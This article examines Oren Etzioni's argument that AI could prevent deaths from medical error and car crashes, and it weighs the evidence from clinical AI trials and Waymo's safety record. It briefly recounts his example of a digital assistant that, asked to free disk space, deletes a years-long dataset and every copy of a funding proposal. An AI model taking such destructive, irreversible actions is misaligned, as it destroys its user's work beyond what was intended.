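# Oren Etzioni's argument that AI will save lives in medicine and driving

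## What Etzioni argued, and where

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, has argued since the mid-2010s that public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) is largely misplaced. Part of his argument is that AI could prevent many of the deaths caused by doctors' mistakes and human drivers. He complains that people who warn about AI tend not to count these deaths, and he has used the point to argue against proposals to slow AI down.

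From 2014 until September 2022, Etzioni was the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up. Before that he spent more than two decades as a professor at the University of Washington, working on software that gathers information from the web. According to AI2's profile of him, *Oren Etzioni*, he helped pioneer online comparison shopping and "open information extraction", in which a program collects sentences from web pages and tries to turn them into usable facts. He has argued about AI policy as an investor and founder as well as a researcher. He has been a venture partner at the Madrona Venture Group since 2000, founded the airfare site Farecast, which Microsoft acquired, and co-founded Vercept, a start-up that the AI developer Anthropic bought in February 2026.

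Etzioni was answering prominent warnings about AI made from 2014 on. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that with AI "we're summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that AI might one day develop weapons people could not understand. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task could be catastrophic. All three were concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

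The people who gave these warnings wanted different things. Bostrom wanted researchers to start early on the problem of control. In *Killer robots won’t doom humanity–but our fears of AI might*, an essay for Quartz, Oren Etzioni and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, reported that Musk wanted policymakers to exert control over AI projects (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016). They also reported that the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach wanted the field to slow down until someone had properly assessed the risks. An argument about the harm of going slowly applies most directly to Wallach's position.

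### The argument in four steps

Etzioni usually makes the argument in a few sentences of a talk or an interview. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Many people die of medical errors (mistakes in diagnosis, treatment or care, including things left undone) and in car crashes. Etzioni states this repeatedly, often with figures.
2. AI can prevent a large share of these deaths. He states this too, though he puts a percentage on it only for driving.
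3. Slowing AI delays the technology, and people die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived. These lives are the cost of delay. Etzioni states the idea in general terms. He leaves it to the listener to work out how a slowdown in research would reach a hospital ward or a car, and how long the delay would last.
4. Anyone who urges restraint must therefore count those deaths against it. Etzioni comes close to this when he accuses pessimists of ignoring AI's benefits, but for the most part he leaves the conclusion implied.

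### From 2014 to 2016

Etzioni made an early version of the argument in his essay "AI won't exterminate us. It will empower us.", which the online magazine Backchannel published on 9 December 2014, according to AI2's press list. He wrote that if unjustified fears lead people to constrain AI, the world could lose advances that would greatly benefit humanity "and even save lives". The sentence appears in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a notice that his department at the University of Washington posted.

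In the May 2016 Quartz essay, Etzioni and his father wrote that AI was already saving tens of thousands of lives by alerting drivers who got too close to other cars. They did not explain the number, which is hard to believe because, by figures Etzioni later used, all road deaths in the United States came to between 30,000 and 40,000 a year. They also asked why certain AI programs had not been available when people badly needed them, and gave the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as an example. They said the staff had to leave before they could shut down the reactors, and a robot could have taken over. The example is poorly chosen because the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The meltdowns followed because the tsunami knocked out the cooling.

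On 20 September 2016, MIT Technology Review published Etzioni's article "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni complained that gloomy forecasts "often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", and gave fewer mistakes in medicine and fewer car crashes as examples. In the best-known reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell quoted that sentence in order to reject it. Etzioni's criticism applies to anyone who predicts harm from AI, whether or not that person wants AI slowed.

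Most of the article dealt with a survey in which Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies: none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose "never". The survey indirectly supports his argument about saving lives, because if superintelligence is a generation away, the deaths of patients and drivers today seem more pressing.

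Etzioni gave the medical claim more detail in an interview that year, reported by Carmichael (2016) in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*. He expected a descendant of Semantic Scholar, AI2's search engine for scientific papers, to understand medical studies and drug interactions well enough to help doctors avoid errors. He also said that preventable medical error was the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals, but qualified this with "I think." A year later he made the claim without that qualification.

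Etzioni was more cautious about AI in driving in 2016 than he was later. In an October interview with Scientific American, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he said that self-driving vehicles would substantially improve safety, but that he was no great fan of cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal. Given what he knew about computer vision, he said he would be "pretty uncomfortable" in one. He preferred a car that could brake for a driver who had fallen asleep, because he thought a person and a machine together can be safer than either alone. The driver alerts in the Quartz essay are similar aids. His early claim about driving therefore rested largely on helping human drivers, and evidence about driverless cars tests a further claim.

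On 19 November 2016 Etzioni gave a TEDx talk in Seattle, with a title that echoed the Backchannel essay. The argument that AI would save lives, which had taken up one sentence in 2014, was the theme of the talk. According to AI2's summary, he made a case for the life-saving benefits of AI "used wisely" and acknowledged growing fears of its abuse.

### 2017, and the line from Eric Horvitz

In January 2017 Etzioni and his father wrote again about the harm of holding AI back. In *Why Regulating AI Is A Mistake*, a Forbes article addressed to President-elect Trump, they warned that regulation might let other nations overtake the United States just as AI was starting to make cars safer. The article opens with a counterexample, the death of a man in a speeding Tesla on autopilot, which had prompted new calls for regulation.

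Etzioni put numbers on the driving claim in September, in a conversation on the Seattle radio station KUOW with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who writes about AI's long-term risks. According to KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule?*, he said that 40,000 people die on highways each year and that research showed AI in cars could prevent as many as 80 percent of those deaths. That would be up to 32,000 lives a year. In a podcast the same year, GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, summarised his view more modestly, saying AI could prevent thousands of fatal crashes annually. On KUOW he also asked "How is AI going to save our life?" instead of whether it would drive people off a cliff. Tegmark agreed that people should pay more attention to the upside.

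Etzioni (2017) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey on 4 October 2017. He raised the possibility of a moratorium on AI work and first answered it by pointing to international competition. He then said there was "a whole other dimension" and turned to AI's benefits. He imagined a cure for an intractable cancer hidden among hundreds of thousands of papers that no researcher has time to read, and described hospital systems that would catch exhausted doctors' mistakes. He also spoke about his 17-year-old son, who texted while driving, and a friend in Seattle who had been hit by a 96-year-old driver. He said that more than 30,000 people died on the highways each year and that better technology could prevent many of those deaths.

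Etzioni presents both the cancer example and the claim about exhausted doctors as cases of AI saving lives, but they are different kinds of claim. A patient who dies because nobody has found a cure has not died from a medical error, and a program that searches the literature has to succeed in a different way from one that checks prescriptions.

Between the cancer and hospital examples, Etzioni quoted a colleague, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who sat on AI2's scientific advisory committee. Horvitz liked to say that "it's the absence of AI technologies that's already killing people". Suppose a patient dies from a drug interaction that nobody noticed but a checking program would have caught. By Horvitz's reasoning, the patient died for lack of the program, and the death should be counted alongside any that AI might cause. The remark leaves open why the technology is absent. It may not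 have been invented, or it may exist but hospitals have not bought it, regulators have not approved it, or doctors ignore its warnings. Slowing AI research would add to the deaths of the first kind but might make little difference to the others.

Horvitz's line is often the nearest Etzioni comes to ranking the dangers, but it does not mention slowing AI. In the Quartz essay, the two Etzionis wrote that slowing innovation in AI "poses far more of a threat to us than killer robots", and that anyone who cared about the future of the human race should want more AI projects. This is a stronger claim than Horvitz's because it ranks the danger of delay above the danger of AI. Both claims are about threats, and neither is a claim that a slowdown is immoral or that its advocates are to blame for particular deaths.

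A month after Stevens, in Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), Etzioni named transport and healthcare as the two most prominent benefits of AI. He said that many driving deaths could be prevented over the next 10 to 20 years. In medicine, he hoped this time that AI would help find new treatments and keep researchers and doctors better informed, and he said of Semantic Scholar that "our goal is very much around saving lives". But he also said that IBM had made outlandish health claims for its Watson system without data to back them, and that AI had a very long way to go before it replaced doctors.

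In the same interview, Etzioni named two warning signs that would show general AI was getting closer: a much better grasp of language and good results on standardized tests. In 2016 no program had scored above 60 percent on the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam. AI systems have since shown both signs, so by his own measure the gap in time between AI's near benefits and its distant dangers is now smaller than his survey suggested.

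### Later statements

For two years Etzioni repeated the Stevens version with little change. He presented it to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in February 2018, in *Written Testimony of Oren Etzioni* (Etzioni, 2018), which follows the lecture so closely that it keeps his request for a show of hands. He gave the annual Gödel Lecture in Vienna on 4 June 2019. Vitt (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that he again quoted Horvitz, agreed with him, and pointed to medical errors by tired and overworked staff. He added, as he had at Stevens, "Human drivers worry me."

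In March 2023, more than 1,000 executives, researchers and scholars called for a six-month pause on advanced AI, which gave Etzioni an obvious occasion to make his argument. He discussed their letter that year at a forum in Aspen, Colorado. In the transcript, Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), he dismisses the pause because it would help competitors and does not mention lives lost to delay. He brought up road deaths later, when an audience member asked whether AI weapons would be worse than human killers. Etzioni replied that AI should be judged against the status quo, not perfection. Some 40,000 people die each year on American highways, he said, and self-driving cars would still kill some people, but far fewer. This comparison added to his argument by answering in advance the objection that driverless cars also crash, but he did not use it against the letter.

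Tegmark and Etzioni met again in autumn 2026, in a video debate for the New York Post. Etzioni (2026) described the debate in *Etzioni on AI*, a GeekWire column of 11 October. The column's opening summary mentions AI incidents and company self-regulation but not medicine or driving, and it is too short to show whether either came up. Etzioni's clearest statements of the argument date mostly from 2016 and 2017, years before ChatGPT and its rivals changed what people meant by AI.

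### Intelligence and autonomy

Etzioni's argument that AI will save lives draws on his view that intelligence and autonomy are different things. In the 2014 essay he wrote that the dystopian picture of AI is wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy". By autonomy he means, at least in his central examples, a system's power to choose its own aims and act on them. At Stevens he drew a two-by-two table to show that a system can have one without the other. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. His example of the reverse was AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because it plays superbly but cannot choose to play a different game.

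This lets Etzioni group self-driving cars with anti-lock brakes and automatic transmission. The car may drive better than its owner, but the owner tells it where to go, and he jokes that a hundred such cars will not band together to take over the White House. If life-saving AI is a tool in this sense, society can use it to prevent deaths without taking on the danger that Musk and Bostrom describe, and with little other downside.

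Etzioni uses "autonomy" in more than one sense, however. When he discusses weapons in the same lecture, the autonomy that frightens him is the power to make "a life or death decision without a human in the loop". A weapon can have that power without choosing its own aims. So can a driverless car, which decides in a fraction of a second whether to brake or swerve, without human approval. The car is therefore autonomous by the test he applies to weapons, even though it is a tool by the test he applies to its destination. The Forbes article is closer to the sense he uses for weapons. In it, he and his father wrote that smart machines would increasingly acquire "some degree of autonomous decision making" and could stray from their programmers' instructions.

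At Stevens, Etzioni gave the example of a digital assistant that he asks to free up space on his hard drive. It deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, along with every copy of a funding proposal. He used the example to show that machines lack common sense, but it also shows that a machine without a will can do serious damage while pursuing exactly the aim a person gave it.

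## Deaths from medical error, and what AI has been shown to prevent

Etzioni called doctor error the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals but named no source. The claim most likely comes from *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016), a paper in the British medical journal BMJ. It estimated that preventable errors kill 251,454 hospital patients a year in the United States, which would put error behind only heart disease and cancer among all causes of death in the country. Etzioni may also have heard the claim from Horvitz, whom he quoted on the absence of AI just before giving the statistic. GeekWire reported that Horvitz also ranked medical error third at a 2016 White House workshop, but put the toll at more than 400,000 deaths a year.

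The two figures rest on much the same evidence. Horvitz's figure is close to the top of the range of 210,000 to 400,000 that John James published in a 2013 review. James's review and the BMJ article drew mostly on the same few studies, so their rough agreement does little to confirm either estimate.

### How researchers reach such totals

American death certificates have no field for medical error, so nobody counts these deaths as they happen. Makary and Daniel estimated them from four earlier sources, three of which were small reviews of patients' records. In such a review, researchers sample hospital admissions and search each record for harm caused by the care rather than the illness. They count the patients who died after such harm and usually estimate what share of the harm was preventable. Multiplying the death rate by that share gives a rate of preventable deaths per admission. Makary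 and Daniel then applied each rate to all 35.4 million US hospital admissions in 2013.

Reviewers of 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals linked 14 deaths to harm from care, a rate of 0.6 percent, and put the preventable share at 63 percent. That gives a preventable death rate of 0.38 percent, or 134,581 deaths across the country. A second review, of 795 admissions to three hospitals, found nine deaths linked to harm from care. In their table, Makary and Daniel count all nine as preventable, which gives 400,201 deaths a year, or about 44,000 for each death in the review. The other two sources gave totals in between, and Makary and Daniel took the plain average of all four.

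### The case for a much lower figure

Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, called the new total "very likely to be wrong". They edited a journal on patient safety and had no wish to play down the problem. Their main objection was that the record reviews measured how often care harms patients, but had no stated method for deciding whether the harm caused a death. They imagined a patient in intensive care with sepsis and failing organs, who gets a rash from an antibiotic that had caused an allergic reaction before. Doctors change the drug, and a week later the patient dies of organ failure. A reviewer would find a preventable harm and a death, although the two were probably unrelated.

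They also objected to the scaling. Some of the rates came from Medicare patients, most of whom are 65 or older, yet Makary and Daniel applied them to all admissions, about a tenth of which are births.

A more direct method is to start with patients who died and ask physicians whether better care would have saved them. Such studies usually find that 1 to 3 percent of hospital deaths were preventable. In the largest study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cited, reviewers judged that 3.6 percent of deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so 3.6 percent would be roughly 25,000. Makary and Daniel's total would be more than a third of all hospital deaths.

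In 2020 Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues pooled eight such studies, covering 12,503 deaths, and estimated that 3.1 percent were preventable. At that rate, the United States would have about 22,000 preventable deaths a year. According to Medical Xpress' *Estimates of preventable hospital deaths are too high, new study shows* (2020), the hospitals were in Canada and Europe, so the American figure is also an extrapolation, though from far more deaths.

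The lower counts may miss some errors. Physicians reading a chart can rarely spot a diagnosis that everyone missed at the time, because American hospitals perform few autopsies. Shojania has estimated that about 5 percent of US hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. All these totals also leave out deaths from errors in clinics, in nursing homes and at home. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Kevin Kavanagh and co-authors still put the hospital toll at about 200,000. They said even 25,000 would mean about five avoidable deaths per hospital each year, which they thought no other industry would get away with.

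If the lower figure of 22,000 to 25,000 deaths a year is right, Etzioni's ranking is wrong and medical error falls outside the ten leading causes of death. Suicide, then the tenth, killed more than 40,000 Americans a year. People still use the old ranking to argue for medical AI. In *In Honor of Patient Safety Day, Four Recommendations to Improve Healthcare Outcomes* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, called medical error the third-largest cause of preventable death and proposed AI tools for reporting it.

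Etzioni's argument does not depend on the ranking, however, since 22,000 deaths is still more than half the number he gives for the roads. But the lower estimate reduces the number of lives AI could save. A program that prevented a third of the deaths would save more than 80,000 people a year on Makary and Daniel's count and about 7,000 on Rodwin's. Many of those patients would also gain little time. When Rodwin and colleagues counted only people with a life expectancy of more than three months, their estimate for the United States fell to about 7,150 deaths a year.

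### Software that catches mistakes

The deaths counted above matter mainly for software that catches clinicians' mistakes, and less for Etzioni's hope that AI will find new treatments.

He also supplied a standard for judging claims about medical AI, "show me", which meant asking what a system can do and ignoring how it is labelled. In his 2017 interview with Xconomy, he said there was "no bigger miscreant" in AI marketing than IBM Watson, and that he had called it "the Donald Trump of A.I." because of its claims about healthcare. He was more sceptical still of products that promised something complex, and more willing to believe in a system trained on plenty of data to make one narrow decision. The obvious way to meet this standard for a claim about saving lives is to show that fewer patients die when their clinicians have the software.

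Breast screening is the kind of narrow task Etzioni trusted AI with. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44 percent with AI.

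Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have harmed them. A better measure is the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include some tumours that radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's aim of showing that AI was not substantially worse. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, with no more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

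AI Consult comes closer to the hospital software that Etzioni had in mind. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The study, which staff of Penda and OpenAI wrote together, did not compare deaths.

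A randomised trial of nearly the same tool, published in 2026, examined patient outcomes more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans.

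Six patients died during the trial, far too few for a comparison. Agweyu and colleagues noted that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial could therefore have missed a benefit. The clinics also already had a strong quality programme, which left less room for improvement. GPT-4o is an old model by the standards of late 2026.

A better model would not remove every obstacle, because clinicians often do not fully follow sound advice. When experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, they rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought most of these decisions were unjustified. Sánchez describes a similar gap in a trial with 50 physicians working through written cases. They scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74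 percent without it, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92 percent.

One randomised trial did find fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial of 15,965 patients in which a program read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned physicians about hospital patients at high risk of dying. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, 3.6 percent of patients whose physicians received the alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients the program had classed as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

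This is the best evidence for Etzioni's medical claim, and it meets his "show me" standard. But it comes from only two hospitals, both in Taiwan, and does not show how many of the deaths involved an error. A physician who acts on a warning may be correcting an oversight or responding to something that even a careful colleague could not have seen in the recording. When the results appeared, the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that none of the 88 randomised trials of medical AI published until then had reducing deaths as its main goal. Etzioni therefore had no such trial to cite in 2017, when he said that error-catching systems "could really save an enormous number of lives".

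Hospitals are now testing similar warnings for cardiac arrest. Horvitz described this use in 2017, according to MedCity News. He spoke of learning from the records of thousands of patients so that doctors could intervene before a patient's organs failed one after another. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), patients had fewer arrests and fewer deaths when staff responded to an alert within 24 hours. But staff chose which alerts to act on, so the patients who got a response may have differed from the others from the start. A randomised trial should give clearer evidence. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (2026), lists deaths in hospital as a secondary outcome.

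### Evidence of harm

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns of sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had not noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The program closely resembled what Etzioni described at Stevens, and its record shows why results from real wards are needed to meet the "show me" test.

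AI may also weaken the skills of the people who use it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent in the three months after. If AI caused the drop, patients are worse off whenever it is unavailable. But the study only compared two periods, so the drop could have other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. An earlier randomised trial found that AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent while doctors were using it.

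A third danger is that doctors trust a wrong answer. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong on purpose, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so the experiment shows that doctors can be misled but not how often this happens in practice.

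None of these three studies measured deaths, and their designs are weaker than those of the large trials that found benefits. But they mean that counting the errors a program catches, without subtracting the errors it introduces, overstates its benefit.

### Finding new treatments

Etzioni's own contribution to finding treatments was Semantic Scholar, a search engine that AI2 extended from computer science to neuroscience and then, in 2017, to biomedicine. At Stevens, Etzioni presented his example of a hidden cancer cure as a "what if", and he named no treatment that the program had helped anyone find. Even a success would be hard to credit to the search engine, because researchers would still have to turn the idea into a drug and test it on patients.

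Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, shows how long that last stage takes. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, found it with AI that does more than search the literature. The company describes it as the first drug from generative AI to enter a Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test that regulators normally require before approval, and said it dosed the first patient on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, so late 2029 at the earliest. Most patients whose lives the drug might extend would start taking it only after approval.

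## Deaths on the road, and what driverless cars have been shown to prevent

Road deaths are easier to count than deaths from medical error. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) keeps a census of fatal crashes, so anyone can check the figures Etzioni used.

Etzioni sometimes put annual road deaths at more than 30,000 and sometimes at 40,000. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 37,806 deaths for 2016 and 37,473 for 2017, so the first figure was low and the second slightly high. The toll climbed to 43,230 in 2021, then fell to 39,254 in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025. He also mentioned a million accidents a year to Xconomy, which was far too low and understated his own case. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, and drivers never report many others.

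### Where the 80 percent comes from

Etzioni did not name the research behind his claim that AI in cars could prevent up to 80 percent of these deaths. The most likely basis is the well-known finding that drivers' mistakes play a part in nearly all crashes. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Denounces Concept of Total Safety From Autonomous Cars* (2020) quotes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, citing a national survey in which driver error was the final failure in more than nine out of ten crashes.

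The survey recorded what drivers did wrong. A computer might have made the same mistakes, so the survey does not show that driverless cars would prevent nine crashes in ten, or even a more cautious eight. For example, if a man who is late for work takes a wet bend too fast and leaves the road, that is driver error, but a driverless car would leave the road too if its makers had set it to travel at the speed its passengers like. Driverless cars might also make mistakes that no person would.

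IIHS (2020) estimated that driverless cars would avoid about a third of the crashes by seeing better than people and never being drunk, asleep or ill. Of the crashes, 23 percent involved only errors of sensing and perceiving, and another 10 percent involved incapacitated drivers. To prevent the rest, the cars' makers would have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives a third as the likely result if automated cars "drive too much like people", not as an upper limit. It also covers crashes of every severity, while Etzioni was talking about deaths. Whether 80 percent is realistic therefore depends on how companies program their cars, and one company now has a large record.

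### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. In its latest figures, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag, and 82 percent fewer that injured anyone. The 95 percent figure is based on a small number of crashes, about 3 compared with the 58 Waymo would have expected.

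The human benchmark comes from police records for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes because people fail to report about a third of them. It counts its own cars' crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 percent fewer serious crashes, so Waymo's lead over human drivers has grown with mileage. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a different test, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 92 percent below that of human drivers in general and 90 percent below that of people driving recent models, a useful comparison because new cars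 are safer whoever drives them.

All these studies involved Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger 2026), published by IIHS in July 2026, was a more independent check that used companies' reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or possibly for only 22 percent. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. Of Waymo's 64 crashes, the researchers thought its car was the main cause in five and possibly in five more.

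Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, though Waymo had only two crashes there.

In San Francisco, too, the estimated reduction in injury crashes depends on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo puts it at 6.71, after weighting the figure towards the busier districts and adding unreported crashes. This is reasonable, since its taxis work in those districts, but it makes the reduction look larger. The reduction is large either way, at 90 percent in Waymo's figures and about 76 percent in the IIHS data.

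### Deaths, empty cars and other gaps

Etzioni claimed that AI would save lives, but there is little evidence on whether driverless cars prevent deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the human rate in their data, human drivers would be expected to have only about one over that distance, and about six over 271 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too little to compare fatal crashes separately and includes them with serious injuries.

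Waymo's most direct evidence on deaths is a simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This supports a figure like Etzioni's, though a company's reconstruction of past crashes is weaker evidence than a count of crashes in actual driving.

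The cars also drive in limited conditions. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and none of Waymo's cities gets much snow. Many Americans die on rural highways, where Waymo has little or no record.

The comparison is even harder because about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags are down by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer about injuries per mile, but empty miles also add traffic. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives carry no passenger. If the share were exactly half, a person who switched from driving to riding in Waymos would replace each mile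 they drove with two Waymo miles, and the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 64 percent.

We also can't infer much about other companies from these results, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate one for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

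### Investigations and failures

In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A human driver may make either mistake, but a software fault can cause the same mistake in every car in the fleet.

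A power cut in San Francisco that month exposed another shared weakness. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes how traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars asked a remote team to confirm what they should do, the requests came faster than staff could answer, and some cars stopped in the road. None crashed. Etzioni compares self-driving cars to anti-lock brakes, but anti-lock brakes don't rely on remote staff, so a backlog of requests can't stop them working across a city.

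Raw crash counts are a poor guide to whether the cars are getting worse. According to Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor.

### How many lives this could save

A simple formula turns a safety record into lives:

deaths avoided a year = annual deaths × share of driving done by the system × reduction in the death rate

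If driverless cars had done 1 percent of American driving in 2024 and cut the death rate on those miles by 80 percent, they would have prevented about 314 of that year's 39,254 road deaths (39,254 × 0.01 × 0.80). Both percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured the reduction in deaths, and the real share of driving is much smaller than 1 percent.

Waymo's mileage totals for March and June 2026 imply that its cars drove about 51 million miles in the three months between them. Americans drive roughly 860 billion miles in a spring quarter, so Waymo's share was about 0.006 percent. If its cars reduced deaths by the same 80 percent, they would prevent about two deaths a year at that mileage. Cars this safe would have to do all the driving to prevent 80 percent of all road deaths, as Etzioni suggested.

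The formula also assumes that driverless cars replace average driving. They would save more lives if they mainly replaced drunk or exhausted drivers, and fewer if they mainly replaced sober taxi drivers or train trips.

### The cost of delay

The figure of two deaths a year understates how many lives a delay could lose. Suppose driverless cars will eventually do half of all driving and cut the death rate on those miles by 80 percent, which would prevent about 15,700 deaths a year at the 2024 toll. If the whole rollout is delayed by a year, the country reaches that level a year late and loses about 15,700 lives in the long run, even if few driverless cars were on the road when the delay began. The loss is smaller if the industry later catches up.

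Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, made the fullest case of this kind in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They tested many assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how fast people would adopt them. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all cases, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over the following decades. Cars that are slightly safer than human drivers save some lives at once, and their makers can keep improving them.

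This is the strongest form of Etzioni's argument about driving, because it counts the deaths that result from waiting for something better. The lives saved are a model's estimates, though, and the largest totals require wide adoption. A company that puts a poor car on the road early may also cause the delay that Kalra and Groves wanted to avoid. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and Cruise's were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

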